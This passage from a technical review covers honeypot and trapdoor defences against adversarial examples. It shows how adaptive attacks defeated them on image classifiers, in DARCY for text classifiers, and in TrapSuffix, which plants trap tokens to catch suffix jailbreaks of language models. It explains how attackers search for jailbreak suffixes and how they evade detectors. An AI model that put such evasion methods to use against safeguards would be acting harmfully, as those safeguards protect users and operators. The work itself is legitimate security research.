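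These tests used handwritten digits, with every class protected. Against the basic design, an oracle attacker succeeded nearly 90% of the time after detection. When the detector used a random 5% of the neurons, success fell to about 40%. Extra trapdoors made little difference, perhaps because the attacker always knew how many there were. An attacker who had to estimate the signatures did somewhat worse, and the two countermeasures together pushed that attacker's success below 40%. The paper attributes the lower success partly to errors in the estimate, which a more persistent attacker could probably reduce.

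These numbers are rough because each point comes from only 50 attacks, ten on each of five networks. A measured success rate of 40% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, even if the attacks are treated as independent. Even at a 40% success rate, an attacker who could make five independent attempts would succeed at least once 92% of the time.

Sampling would help a little, but it might not help much against a better attack. The similarity over a small sample of neurons is a noisy estimate of the similarity over all of them, so an attack that only just gets below the threshold will fail on some samples. But if the attacker gets the overall similarity far below the threshold, most samples will give a low value too, even though the attacker doesn't know which neurons the owner will pick. Tests of random defences usually allow for this. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of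 Security* (2018) states the convention that the attacker knows the distribution of the random choices but not the choices themselves.

Shan and colleagues wrote that both attacks "effectively break" the basic version of the defence. They called their results on the countermeasures preliminary and left stronger attacks to future work. Carlini did not test the version with countermeasures in his 2020 paper.

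### The 2021 test of the strengthened defence

Bryniarski and colleagues, including Carlini, published the stronger attack a year later. They attacked the inventors' own CIFAR-10 network with random neuron sampling turned on. For each image, they targeted a randomly chosen wrong class and kept the perturbation within $\varepsilon = 8$. They counted an attack as successful only if the network predicted the chosen class and the detector did not flag the image.

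| Attack | False positive rate | Success at $\varepsilon \approx 2.6$ | Success at $\varepsilon = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure quoted from the original defence | 5% | 2% | not given |
| Stronger of the two new attacks | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| Stronger of the two new attacks | 50% | 93% | 92% |

At a false positive rate of 5%, every attack succeeded, even with changes of less than three brightness levels per pixel. The result at 50% is more striking, because a detector with that setting rejects half of all harmless images. It still missed 92% of the attacks at the standard limit, so nearly all of the adversarial images looked less like the trapdoor than a typical harmless image did. (The paper's text says that success stayed above 99.9% at this setting, which contradicts its own table. The abstract of the 2022 conference version by Bryniarski and colleagues repeats the main claim, 0% accuracy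 at a 0% detection rate, and gives no figure for the 50% setting.)

The 2% figure overstates the contrast. Bryniarski and colleagues do not say which experiment it comes from, and the original paper had already reported far higher success rates for adaptive attacks, though on handwritten digits. A fairer comparison is between roughly 40% and 100%, although these figures come from different datasets, and the 100% still means the countermeasure failed completely in this test.

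They had converted the network from one software library to another, and errors in the conversion could have made the attack look more effective than it was. They therefore sent their adversarial images to the defence's inventors, who confirmed that the images got past the original detector.

The attackers had full access to the detector, which the original threat model rules out. The paper also describes the defence as leaving out one random set of neurons, the same set when recording the signature and when checking an image. The inventors had proposed changing the set unpredictably while the system runs, and an attacker with full access to a fixed set would not have faced that. So nobody in this exchange tested the stronger attack against the most favourable case for the owner, a secret detector with a constantly changing sample. Relying on that case would still be a mistake, because attackers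 can easily estimate the signature and their images ended up far below the threshold.

### Does it help to make attacks more expensive?

Trapdoors may still stop attackers who are not experts, even if an expert can break them. They catch standard attacks from people who have never heard of trapdoors, so they would give useful alarms to an owner who expects mostly off-the-shelf attacks.

A determined attacker, however, needs little extra effort. The 2020 break took one specialist an afternoon. The 2021 attack on CIFAR-10 took a few minutes on a single graphics processor, and the team put its code online, so later attackers do not have to repeat the research. An adaptive attack also broke AI-Guardian, a later defence that also relies on a planted backdoor. Meanwhile, the owner still has to accept longer training, a small loss of accuracy and false alarms.

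### Why a better detector would be hard to build

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a general reason to doubt that a different signature or a better measure of similarity would be enough. He compares detectors with robust classifiers, which must classify altered images correctly rather than reject them. Many researchers had assumed that detection was easier, but Tramèr proves that anyone with a detector that withstands all perturbations up to $\varepsilon$ could, in principle, use it to build a classifier that withstands all perturbations up to $\varepsilon/2$.

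Here a detector withstands attacks on a picture $x$ if it accepts and correctly classifies $x$ itself, and either rejects or correctly classifies every version of $x$ within distance $\varepsilon$. Suppose an attacker has moved $x$ by at most $\varepsilon/2$, to $\hat{x}$. The new classifier works as follows:

1. It runs the detector on $\hat{x}$. If the detector accepts the image, the classifier gives the detector's answer.
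2. If the detector rejects $\hat{x}$, the classifier looks for any image $x'$ within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ that the detector accepts, and gives the answer for $x'$.

The search in the second step always finds something, because the original picture $x$ is itself within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$. Whatever image it finds is close enough to $x$ for the detector's guarantee to apply:

$$d(x, x') \;\le\; d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} \;=\; \varepsilon$$

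The detector accepted $x'$, so its answer must be correct. By the same reasoning, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

Nobody could run this classifier in practice. With $\varepsilon/2 = 4$, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image has up to nine possible settings, which gives about $10^{2931}$ images to search in the worst case. Tramèr offers the theorem as a check on published claims. If a detector's results would imply a classifier far better than any that exists, either the detector is an enormous breakthrough or the results are wrong. He sees no evidence that unlimited computation at the moment of classification would make classifiers much more robust, since a lack of training data seems to be what limits them.

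He checked 14 published detectors and found that the claims made for 12 of them were too strong. One was reported to have 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, while the best classifier had 30% against perturbations half as large. Defences with a mathematical proof of robustness, whose results can't be overstated, fit the theorem closely. One such classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% at $\varepsilon = 4$, and one such detector had 37% at $\varepsilon = 8$.

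Trapdoors were not among the 14, but the published numbers allow the same calculation. Tramèr subtracts the false positive rate, the share of missed attacks and the ordinary error rate from 100%. For the CIFAR-10 network with every class protected, the false positive rate was 5% and the ordinary error rate was 13.1%. The detector missed at most 2.7% of the four attacks with a fixed limit of 8, which leaves 79.2%. The best classifier in his comparison reached 79% at $\varepsilon = 4$, so the figure claimed for trapdoors almost exactly matched the best known method. This check would not have exposed trapdoors, but it would have given enough reason for suspicion, since a few faint squares in the training images were supposed to match years of work on robust training. Under the 2021 attack, the corresponding figure is close to zero.

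The theorem covers every harmful image within $\varepsilon$, including any that no attacker could find in a reasonable time. A defence could in theory still protect the model by making harmful images very hard to find. Trapdoors were an attempt to do that, but the attackers found such images within minutes.

### Where robust classification stands in 2026

Because the two problems are closely linked, progress in robust classification is a fair guide to what future detectors could achieve. The main method is adversarial training, in which the owner attacks the network throughout training and trains it to classify the altered images correctly. Researchers compare results on RobustBench, a public ranking of networks tested with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four strong attacks. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench for $\varepsilon = 8$, published between 2018 and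 2024.

Classifying even small images into ten classes accurately under attack remains an unsolved problem. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists an accuracy under attack of 70.69% for a 2023 network, which it treats as the state of the art, and 43.21% for a simpler network from 2020. The best figure must be somewhat higher, because *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks the 2023 network fifth and a larger network first. By the reverse of Tramèr's theorem, a classifier with 70.69% accuracy under attack at $\varepsilon = 8$ implies a detector with the same accuracy at $\varepsilon = 16$. But that detector would be impractically slow, and it would accept and correctly classify only about 71% of clean images.

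Adversarial training usually makes a network less accurate on clean images, a trade-off that *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still describes as common. Trapdoors avoid most of that loss. The CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell by only 0.4 percentage points, but it has almost no protection against an attacker who knows about the trapdoor. By contrast, the 2023 network still classifies about seven in ten images correctly under AutoAttack at the same limit.

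## Can attacks be redirected to a chosen output instead of being flagged?

Trapdoors leave the network's wrong answer unchanged, so only the separate signature check keeps anyone from acting on it. An owner might prefer attacks to produce a harmless output instead. *Graph Neural Backdoor* (Yang, Li and Li, 2024), a survey of backdoors in networks that process graphs, describes trapdoors as if they already did this.

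According to Yang and colleagues, the defender uses adversarial perturbations as triggers, relabels the altered training examples with a category unrelated to the task, such as "error", and fine-tunes the network on them. They say the trapdoor then attracts every attack and sends it to a "designated useless category". They cite Shan (2021), *Using Honeypots to Catch Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks*, a one-page text listed as an invited talk in the proceedings of ACM's *MTD '21*. Its abstract opens almost exactly like that of the trapdoor paper, whose 2019 version has the same title as the talk. Yang and colleagues are therefore describing the trapdoor defence, but their description does not match it.

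In Shan and colleagues' design, the triggers are squares of random noise, and the owner needs no adversarial examples for training. The owner labels the altered images with the real class that the trapdoor protects, so the network has no useless category, and a successful attack reaches the class the attacker wanted. Yang and colleagues also mention that the defender plants a separate backdoor for every class, which is true of trapdoors, but there would be little reason to do this if all attacks ended in the same category.

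Graph networks take inputs made of nodes and connections, such as social networks or molecules. For these networks, Yang and colleagues suggest hiding the honeypot from attackers who look for one by varying the trapdoors, replacing them regularly, adding noise, or returning random outputs instead of a fixed one. They also propose research on transferring a honeypot from one domain to another.

### A class reserved for attacks

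The survey's description fits an older kind of defence much better. Two years before the first trapdoor paper, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, gave a classifier one additional output, the outlier class, and trained it to put adversarial examples there. They first trained an ordinary network and attacked it to produce an adversarial example $x'$ for each training image $x$. Then they trained a new network on batches that were two-thirds clean images and one-third adversarial ones, which amounts to minimising

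$$\min_\theta \;\; \tfrac{2}{3}\,\ell(F_\theta(x), y) \;+\; \tfrac{1}{3}\,\ell(F_\theta(x'), y_{\text{out}})$$

The loss for a single trapdoor has nearly the same form, but its second part contains a planted pattern and a protected label instead of a real attack and the outlier class $y_{\text{out}}$.

Grosse and colleagues tested the network on handwritten digits with two attacks, FGSM and the Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA), both computed directly on the new network. JSMA repeatedly finds the most useful pixel to change and changes it. They aimed it at the real class that the network ranked second most likely. FGSM could change each pixel by up to 40% of the brightness range, and JSMA could change up to 80 of the 784 pixels. The table shows the results when they trained the outlier class on one attack and tested it on the same attack or the other one.

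| Trained on | Tested on | Sent to the outlier class | Given the true class | Wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | FGSM | 99.99% | 0% | 0.01% |
| JSMA | JSMA | 83.76% | 0.02% | 16.22% |
| JSMA | FGSM | 98.45% | 0.22% | 1.33% |
| FGSM | JSMA | 9.63% | 0% | 90.37% |

The last row shows the main weakness, as a network that had learned to reject almost every FGSM example failed against nine in ten JSMA examples. The review *Adversarial Examples* (2018) concludes more generally that the defender needs data on an attack before training the outlier class, so the network stays open to new attacks. Trapdoors don't have this particular problem, because the owner can plant them without choosing an attack to train on.

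The extra class slightly reduced accuracy on clean digits, from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%, and the network assigned about 0.5% of clean digits to the outlier class.

The defence did much worse on Android malware, where the input is a list of 955 features that an app either has or lacks. JSMA fooled the original network almost every time by changing an average of 2.3 features. After training with the outlier class, it succeeded just as often but needed an average of 5.8 changes. Grosse and colleagues correctly describe this as a 150% increase in the number of changes an attacker must make, but 5.8 out of 955 features is still very few.

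### Why attackers can go around the extra class

In a footnote, Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that optimisation-based attacks can defeat their defence, though they need more computation. A likely reason is that the network's output probabilities add up to 1, so raising the probability of the attacker's target class takes probability away from the other classes, including the outlier class.

Suppose the network gives an altered stop sign a probability of 0.70 for "outlier", 0.25 for "20 km/h" and 0.05 for "stop", so it rejects the picture. The attacker's loss on "20 km/h" is $-\ln 0.25 \approx 1.39$, and the search continues to lower it. Once the probability of "20 km/h" reaches 0.60, the loss is down to 0.51. The other two classes share the remaining 0.40, so the network no longer rejects the picture. The attacker did not have to know that the outlier class existed, because an ordinary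 targeted attack already lowers the combined probability of all other classes.

A trapdoor, by contrast, lowers the loss on the attacker's own target, which draws a targeted search towards the trapdoor. An extra class does not have this effect. Only an untargeted attack could be drawn to it, because landing in the outlier class counts as leaving the true one, and FGSM cannot change direction after its single step. This probably explains part of the near-perfect detection of FGSM in the table. An attacker whose images keep getting rejected can switch to a targeted attack.

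A defender could add the new attacks to the training set and retrain the network. The network would then learn to reject those too, but the attacker could search it again for places that the training had not covered. Other detectors have had similar problems. *Playing it Safe* (2019), which studies classifiers that may decline to answer, notes that many proposed detectors had already failed against attacks designed to fool the classifier and the detector together.

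### A label for invalid inputs

*Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems* (Hosseini, Chen and colleagues, 2017) addresses an easier problem, in which attackers cannot see the network's weights and have to rely on adversarial examples crafted on a substitute network. Such attacks were still a serious threat. With a substitute trained on only 100 labelled digits and no queries to the target network, 66% of targeted attacks transferred when the attacker could alter 10% of the pixels, and 78% transferred when the attacker could alter 20%.

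They observed that an adversarial example made on a substitute network affects the target network like a noisy version of an example made on the target itself. An ordinary classifier's outputs change smoothly, so the noisy version usually gets the same wrong answer. They therefore trained the network to assign less probability to the original class as the perturbation grows, and to give the lost probability to an additional label, NULL, meaning an invalid input.

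The starting point is the standard loss for adversarial training, with a weight $\beta$ between 0 and 1:

$$\min_\theta \;\; \beta\,\ell(F_\theta(x), y) \;+\; (1-\beta)\,\ell(F_\theta(x'), y)$$

This loss trains the network to give the altered picture $x'$ its true class $y$. NULL labelling in effect replaces the second $y$ with a mixed label whose NULL share depends on the size of the perturbation. A stop sign with a few altered pixels might get a label of 80% "stop" and 20% NULL, which makes its loss $-0.8\ln p_{\text{stop}} - 0.2\ln p_{\text{NULL}}$, where $p$ is the probability the network assigns to each class. A heavily altered sign might get 10% "stop" and 90% NULL. Grosse and colleagues instead give every training attack the same outlier label, however small the perturbation.

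Hosseini and colleagues report that the trained network resisted a wide range of transferred attacks on digits and traffic signs and kept its accuracy on clean images. But the defence assumes that the attacker doesn't have the network's weights. Trapdoors are meant for attackers who do. Such an attacker can run a targeted search directly on the network, and the NULL class hinders that search as little as the outlier class does.

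### An abstain class with guarantees

By 2021, adaptive attacks had broken most detectors. Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021), in *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection*, concluded that a detector needs a mathematical guarantee. They also added a class, called the abstain class, but they trained the network against every perturbation within the limit $\varepsilon$ instead of against a collection of known attacks. The network handles an attacked picture properly if it gives either the true class or "abstain". *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (2022) summarises the training loss as

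$$L_{\text{worst}} \;+\; \lambda_1\, L_{\text{either}} \;+\; \lambda_2\, L_{\text{clean}}$$

$L_{\text{clean}}$ is the ordinary loss on clean pictures. $L_{\text{worst}}$ is the loss under the worst perturbation allowed, with no credit for abstaining. The middle term gives credit for abstaining by using the smaller of the loss on the true class and the loss on "abstain". The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ balance the three terms. Without $L_{\text{clean}}$ and $L_{\text{worst}}$, a network could keep the middle term low by abstaining on everything.

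Nobody can try every perturbation, so the training relies on interval bound propagation. This technique replaces each pixel with the range of values the attacker could give it, such as 192 to 208 for a pixel of 200 when $\varepsilon = 8$, and calculates through every layer how far the scores could move. Suppose it gives these ranges for a stop sign:

- "stop": 1 to 6
- "20 km/h": 0 to 3
- "abstain": 3.5 to 5

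The score for "stop" could fall below the score for "20 km/h", so a network with only those two classes would have no guarantee against misclassifying the sign. But the lowest possible score for "abstain" is above the highest possible score for "20 km/h", so no permitted change can make the network output "20 km/h".

The guarantee holds even against unknown attacks, but it covers only some of the pictures. The ranges tend to widen from layer to layer, and once they overlap, the calculation proves nothing about the picture, even if no attack on it would succeed. Sheikholeslami and colleagues reported results on CIFAR-10 for $\varepsilon = 8$ and $\varepsilon = 16$. Guaranteed accuracy can be low (37% for the proven detector that Tramèr examined), but a better attack cannot lower it, unlike the accuracy claimed for most detectors.

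"Improving Adversarial Robustness" tries to improve such guarantees by giving the network several abstain classes. Ordinary training sends all the attacks to a small fraction of these classes, so the method adds a loss term that spreads attacks more evenly among them.

Abstaining also involves a trade-off that better training may not remove. In *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021) proved that, for problems with two classes, a classifier that can abstain can become more robust only by performing worse on unaltered inputs, no matter how the designer chooses when it abstains. They found the same trade-off in numerical experiments on handwritten digits with more than two classes.

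### Putting the trigger on every input

*AI-Guardian* (Zhu, Zhang and Chen, 2023) used a planted backdoor to recover the correct answer. The idea came from the observation that when a picture contains both a trigger and an adversarial perturbation, the trigger usually determines a backdoored network's answer. Zhao and Wressnegger (2024) later found support for this in some backdoors, showing that those that are easy to identify are often so deeply rooted in the network that an attacker can hardly change the answer for a triggered picture.

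AI-Guardian therefore adds a secret trigger to every picture that arrives, honest or not. An ordinary backdoor would then give every picture the same class, so Zhu and colleagues planted one that shuffles the classes. Write $t(x)$ for the picture with the trigger, which overwrites some of the pixels, and $P$ for a secret permutation, a rule that pairs each class with another one. The network learns to answer $y$ for the plain picture and $P(y)$ for the triggered one. The protected classifier $G$ (a capital, to keep it apart from the activations $g(x)$) then undoes the shuffle:

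$$G(x) = P^{-1}\big(F(t(x))\big)$$

Take three classes, and let $P$ turn "stop" into "20 km/h", "20 km/h" into "priority road", and "priority road" into "stop". An attacker has the network $F$ but not the secrets, and alters a stop sign until $F$ classifies it as "priority road". The owner's server adds the trigger before classifying the picture:

| Picture sent to the server | Answer of $F$ with the trigger | Final answer after $P^{-1}$ |
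|---|---|---|
| Clean stop sign | 20 km/h | Stop |
| Attacked stop sign, trigger stronger | 20 km/h | Stop |
| Attacked stop sign, perturbation stronger | Priority road | 20 km/h |

In the second row, the user gets the right answer despite the attack. In the third row, the perturbation overpowers the trigger, but the attacker still doesn't get the intended class. To make the server output "priority road", the attacker would have to make $F$ classify the triggered picture as "stop". An attacker who doesn't know $P$ has no obvious reason to try that.

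The backdoor competes with the perturbation on the owner's server rather than attracting the attacker's search, so this defence isn't a honeypot in the strict sense. Keeping the trigger secret is also more important than it is for a trapdoor, because there is no separate detector as a backup.

Zhu and colleagues reported that AI-Guardian cut the average success rate of attacks from 97.3% to 3.2%, lowered accuracy on clean data by 0.9%, and made predictions 0.36% slower. They acknowledged that the defence has no theoretical guarantee and that the owner has to keep the trigger safe. They considered the second limitation manageable because the trigger stays on the server and existing methods for finding backdoors had failed to recover it.

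In *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, Carlini (2023) re-evaluated the defence on handwritten digits, under the conditions Zhu and colleagues had set. Robustness fell from the claimed 98% to 8%. When each pixel could change by up to a quarter of the brightness range, 92% of targeted attacks on Zhu and colleagues' original model reached the chosen class. The other 8% of the pictures were also misclassified, so accuracy fell to 0%. The attack worked because the defence's secrets could be inferred. Zhu and colleagues acknowledged that the attack defeats their defence.

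Carlini had suspected this from the original results alone. The original paper reported that attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time even when they could change each pixel by twice the full brightness range. An attacker allowed to make changes that large can replace a picture of a stop sign with a real picture of another sign, so a working attack should succeed almost always. The low success rate meant that the test attacks were failing for reasons that had little to do with the strength of the defence. Carlini had GPT-4, a language model from 2023, write all the attack code from his instructions, and remarked that he would have been faster writing it by hand.

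### Alarm, rejection and correction

The choice between correcting attacked inputs and rejecting them matters less for security than it might seem. Tramèr proved a link between detection and classification, so if correction is too difficult, rejection probably won't be easy either. The two responses differ in what they give users and attackers.

| Response | Example | What the user receives | What the attacker can learn |
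|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Trapdoors | The network's answer, unless the owner steps in | Nothing, if the owner keeps the alarm silent |
| Rejection | Outlier, NULL and abstain classes | No answer | That the picture failed, and roughly where rejection begins |
| Correction | AI-Guardian | The right answer, if the defence works | That the attack failed, but not necessarily why |

A silent alarm reveals the least to the attacker, but the attack succeeds in the meantime. An online service could accept that for a few pictures while it collects evidence against an account, but a face-recognition gate could not, because the intruder would already be inside. If the owner blocks the flagged picture instead, the attacker sees the rejection and learns as much as they would from an outlier class.

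An attacker who can keep sending pictures can learn from rejections. Suppose the network rejects a perturbation at full strength, and the attacker can scale it down in 256 steps. If the network rejects every version above a certain strength, the attacker can find that strength in eight queries, since each one halves the range. The attacker can then look for a perturbation that works just below it. Limiting the number of queries slows this down, but it also restricts honest users who need to try again after the network wrongly rejects their pictures.

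Correcting the output is the only response that lets a car keep driving when someone has tampered with a road sign. It also hides more from the attacker, who cannot easily tell a successful defence from a perturbation that was too weak. This advantage shrinks if the service returns a score for every class, as AI-Guardian's threat model allowed, because the scores carry much more information than a single answer. Correction alone doesn't warn the owner of an attack. AI-Guardian could do so by comparing $F(x)$ with $G(x)$, which should agree on clean pictures, but an attacker who can fool $G$ might be able to fool $F$ in the same way at the same time.

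A defence could also redirect attacks to the "useless category" in the survey of graph backdoors, if that category's output looked like an ordinary answer. An attacker might then waste time on it without noticing the diversion. But the defence would give the same answer to honest users whose inputs it mistook for attacks, and they would have no reason to doubt it. At a false positive rate of 5%, one honest user in twenty would act on a misidentified road sign or person. Redirection is more practical where the substitute output can be harmless to everyone who receives it, as in some defences for language models.

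## Do trapdoors work for text classifiers and language models?

The original trapdoor is a faint pattern blended into the pixels of a picture, so it can't be used in text. Two later defences, DARCY and TrapSuffix, plant words or fragments of words instead. DARCY protects text classifiers, such as those that sort film reviews into positive and negative, while TrapSuffix protects language models that answer questions. Both rely on the attacker's search ending at the planted text.

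### What changes with text

A text model reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A pixel can go from 200 to 201, but there is no token halfway between "movie" and "film", so an attacker cannot follow the gradient in small steps as PGD does. The gradient still roughly indicates which replacement tokens would lower the loss, and the attacker tries the most promising ones.

Text attackers also face a different limit. An image attack usually changes every pixel slightly, whereas a text attack changes only a few tokens but can replace them with any others. The limit $\varepsilon$ kept most image attackers from reproducing the trapdoor, but a text attacker who is allowed to add two words can add the trapdoor words.

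*A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY* (Le, Park and Lee, 2020) presents a defence against UniTrigger, an attack that searches for one short phrase that pushes texts of all kinds into a single class. UniTrigger is the textual counterpart of a universal adversarial perturbation. Putting "zoning zoombie" in front of "this movie is awesome" made a classifier classify the review as negative. On two sets of film reviews, two-token phrases cut a convolutional classifier's accuracy to between 0.2% and 2.8%. Three attacks that chose changes to each review individually, altering up to two tokens, left it at 26% to 92%.

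This strength also helps the defender. A phrase that has to work on thousands of texts cannot exploit the quirks of any one of them, so the attacker has to search for a shortcut that works on all of them, such as a backdoor.

### How DARCY chooses and plants its words

For images, random noise was good enough as a trapdoor. Le and colleagues instead search for suitable words, because words already mean something to the classifier. "Awful" would be a poor trapdoor for the class "positive", since the network would have to learn the opposite of what real reviews teach it. The owner chooses $K$ trapdoor words for each class as follows:

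1. Train the classifier for a single pass through the data, so that it roughly knows the classes but can still learn new shortcuts easily.
2. Collect candidate words that are close in meaning to the trapdoors already chosen for the class and far from those of other classes, and draw a random sample of them.
3. Add each candidate to texts from the other classes and average the outputs of the classifier's last layer. Keep the word whose average least resembles the usual outputs for those other classes.
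4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every class has $K$ words.

The search is quick, taking about 14 seconds to find five words per class for film reviews with a vocabulary of 19,000 words, and 96 seconds for news articles with a vocabulary of 91,000.

The owner then trains the classifier with the loss used for images when every class is protected, but $\Delta_t$ is now the set of trapdoor words for class $y_t$, which the owner adds to the text. Le and colleagues found that adding trapdoors to at most 15% of the texts from other classes generally worked well. At much larger percentages, the detector could memorise the exact words and miss similar ones.

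The detector is a second, small network $D$, which reads the output of the classifier's last layer, $g(x)$, and returns the probability that the text contains an attack phrase. The owner trains it on clean texts $x$ and trapdoored texts $x'$:

$$\min_D \;\; -\sum_{x} \ln\big(1 - D(g(x))\big) \;-\; \sum_{x'} \ln D(g(x'))$$

(Le and colleagues print the two terms in the opposite order, which would make $D$ high for clean texts, contrary to their description.) A single network replaces the image version's separate signatures and thresholds, so the owner doesn't have to calibrate a threshold for each class.

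### The "queen gambit" example

Le and colleagues illustrate the method with "queen gambit" as the trapdoor for the class "positive". Suppose the training set contains the negative review "this movie is such a waste". The owner keeps it and adds a copy, labelled positive, that reads "queen gambit this movie is such a waste".

After training on such copies, the classifier might give the altered review a 97% probability of being positive, for a loss of 0.03, while still classifying the plain review as negative. The detector learns to distinguish the two using the last layer's output.

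An attacker now looks for a phrase that makes the classifier label negative reviews as positive. Adding "wonderful" to one review might raise the probability of a positive label to 40%, for a loss of 0.92. Adding the trapdoor phrase, "Queen gambit", gives a loss of 0.03 on this review and about the same on every other, so a search that averages the loss over many reviews should select it. The detector then flags any review containing the phrase.

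The owner could search incoming texts for the trapdoor words "queen gambit", but the attacker may find a similar phrase instead, such as "king gambit". A word search would miss that phrase, but the detector may catch it if it affects the last layer similarly. Honest writers can also use trapdoor words, so "queen gambit" would be a poor choice for a site where people review the chess series *The Queen's Gambit*.

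### How many attacks DARCY catches

Le and colleagues tested trapdoors on a recurrent network, a convolutional network and BERT, a language model with 109 million parameters. They used four datasets: two of film reviews, one of subjective and objective sentences, and AG News, whose articles fall into four topics. Against attackers who did not know about the trapdoors, the detector's AUC was 0.99 in most cases, with a false positive rate below 1% on average. Planting the trapdoors also raised the classifiers' F1 score, which combines missed and false classifications, by 0.34% on clean text. Le and colleagues attribute this improvement to the additional training data.

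In a case study, a classifier distinguished real from fake news with 75% accuracy. Adding a fixed three-token phrase to the end of each article cut its accuracy to 5% on real news and 16% on fake news. Seventy-eight people rated the articles about as readable with the phrase as without it, so human readers might not object to it. With three trapdoors, DARCY detected up to 99% of these attacks.

Peng, He and colleagues (2024), in *Bypassing DARCY Defense*, ran DARCY on the same four datasets and found many more false alarms. It caught 85% to 100% of ordinary universal attacks but also flagged 1.6% to 41.3% of harmless texts. Its AUC was only about 0.50 for three attacks that reword each text separately. This leaves a large share of text attacks uncovered, though it is unsurprising because the planted words attract searches for universal phrases, and Le and colleagues claimed nothing more.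 The false alarms are harder to dismiss, because the detector rejected more than a quarter of harmless texts in four of the twelve tests, two with a recurrent network and two with BERT.

### Attackers who know about DARCY

Le and colleagues tested six kinds of attacker. Their "oracle" has the detection network itself, unlike the oracle in the image tests.

| Attacker | Difference from the standard attack | Result |
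|---|---|---|
| Novice | None | AUC 0.99 in most cases |
| Advanced | Skips the 20 most promising tokens at each step | With five trapdoors per class, 85–100% detected |
| Adaptive | Builds a copy of the detector from phrases found in earlier attacks | Near 0% detected with one trapdoor, over 98% with ten or more |
| Advanced adaptive | Does both, skipping up to ten tokens | Detection falls by up to 20% with five trapdoors or fewer, and not at all with 15 |
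| Oracle | Has the real detector | Detection falls sharply, whatever the number of trapdoors |
| Black-box | Attacks a copy of the classifier made through queries | Trapdoors carry over to some degree on three datasets |

A single trapdoor per class is not enough. Against the advanced attacker, it caught 2% to 51% of attacks in seven of eight tests. In the eighth, it caught 88% but also flagged 80% of harmless texts. Five trapdoors flagged only 0.1% to 9.3% of harmless texts.

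Extra trapdoors help much more here than they did for images, where planting several per class made little difference. This seems to be because UniTrigger keeps finding the same few trapdoors, even when it starts from different random words. An attacker who copies the detector therefore learns to avoid only those few, and the next search runs into another. Giving the attacker more searches did not change this in Le and colleagues' tests. But the protection depends on UniTrigger's narrow search, and they left open whether it holds for other models and datasets. An attacker with a more varied search might find many more of the trapdoors.

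The advanced attacker also faced a much simpler defence, in which the owner runs UniTrigger against the classifier several times and trains a detector on the phrases it finds. This needs no trapdoors and leaves the classifier unchanged. DARCY with five trapdoors caught more attacks in seven of the eight tests, by margins of 2.5 to 53.5 percentage points. In the eighth, BERT on film reviews, the simpler method caught 95% of attacks and DARCY caught 85%. Trapdoors help most where the classifier has many natural weaknesses, as in one of the film-review sets, because a few trial attacks cannot find them all.

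Pruning generally damaged the classifier before it removed the trapdoors. When Le and colleagues deleted half of the convolutional network's parameters, its F1 score fell by 30.5% on average, but the detector's AUC was still about 0.93 on three datasets. On the fourth, the AUC was only 0.50.

In the oracle test, the most worrying one, Peng and colleagues also used the detector's outputs and lowered the detection rate by at least 40.8 percentage points for recurrent networks and 90.6 for convolutional ones. DARCY therefore depends on keeping its detector secret at least as much as the image version does. Its good results against adaptive attackers come from its own inventors, and the image defence had also looked stronger in its inventors' tests than it was.

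### TrapSuffix: traps for language models

Developers train language models to refuse harmful questions, and a jailbreak is an input that gets around the refusal. Some jailbreaks add a suffix, a short string of tokens that may be meaningless to people, after the harmful question. The attacker searches for a suffix that makes the model likely to begin a compliant answer. A vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens allows over $10^{100}$ suffixes of 20 tokens, too many to block with a list of forbidden strings.

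Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) designed *TrapSuffix* to make an attacker's search either get stuck at a suffix that produces only harmless answers or succeed with one that contains recognisable trap tokens. They published the defence in February 2026 and renamed it Snare in a later version of the paper.

The owner picks 100 trap tokens that rarely occur in ordinary writing. In two of the three models tested, one of them is "String" without a space in front. The owner then fine-tunes the model on harmful questions followed by random suffixes, some with trap tokens substituted in. Let $J(s)$ be the attacker's loss for suffix $s$, so that a low value means the model is likely to give the harmful answer. If $s$ is a random suffix and $s'$ is the version with trap tokens, the first two parts of the training loss are

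$$L_1 = \max\big(0,\; J(s') - J(s) + 0.42\big), \qquad L_2 = 2 - J(s')$$

$L_1$ makes the trap suffix look better to the attacker than the random one, by a margin of 0.42. $L_2$ raises the attacker's loss on the trap suffix, so that choosing it is still not enough to get the harmful answer.

Suppose both suffixes start with a loss of 1.8, which means the harmful answer has a probability of $e^{-1.8} \approx 17\%$. Then $L_1 = 0.42$ and $L_2 = 0.2$. If training raises $J(s)$ to 3.0 and $J(s')$ to 2.5, $L_1$ drops to 0 and $L_2$ to −0.5. The trap suffix now works better for the attacker than the other suffix, but it gives the harmful answer a probability of only 8%.

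Three more terms complete the objective, which is the plain sum of all five:

- $L_3$ shapes the gradient so that a trap token appears to be the best replacement for a token in the suffix.
- $L_4$ makes the model prefer a harmless answer without a refusal phrase over the harmful answer when a trap token is present. Some automated attacks stop once the reply no longer contains words like "I'm sorry", so they would stop at this decoy.
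- $L_0$ is the ordinary training loss on about 15,000 everyday instructions and responses, meant to preserve the model's usefulness.

Fine-tuning uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds small matrices to the model and leaves its original weights unchanged. These matrices amount to at most about 0.1% of the model's parameters.

### Do the traps stop the attacks?

As long as $L_1$ is above zero, $J(s')$ cancels out of the sum of the first two terms:

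$$L_1 + L_2 = 2.42 - J(s)$$

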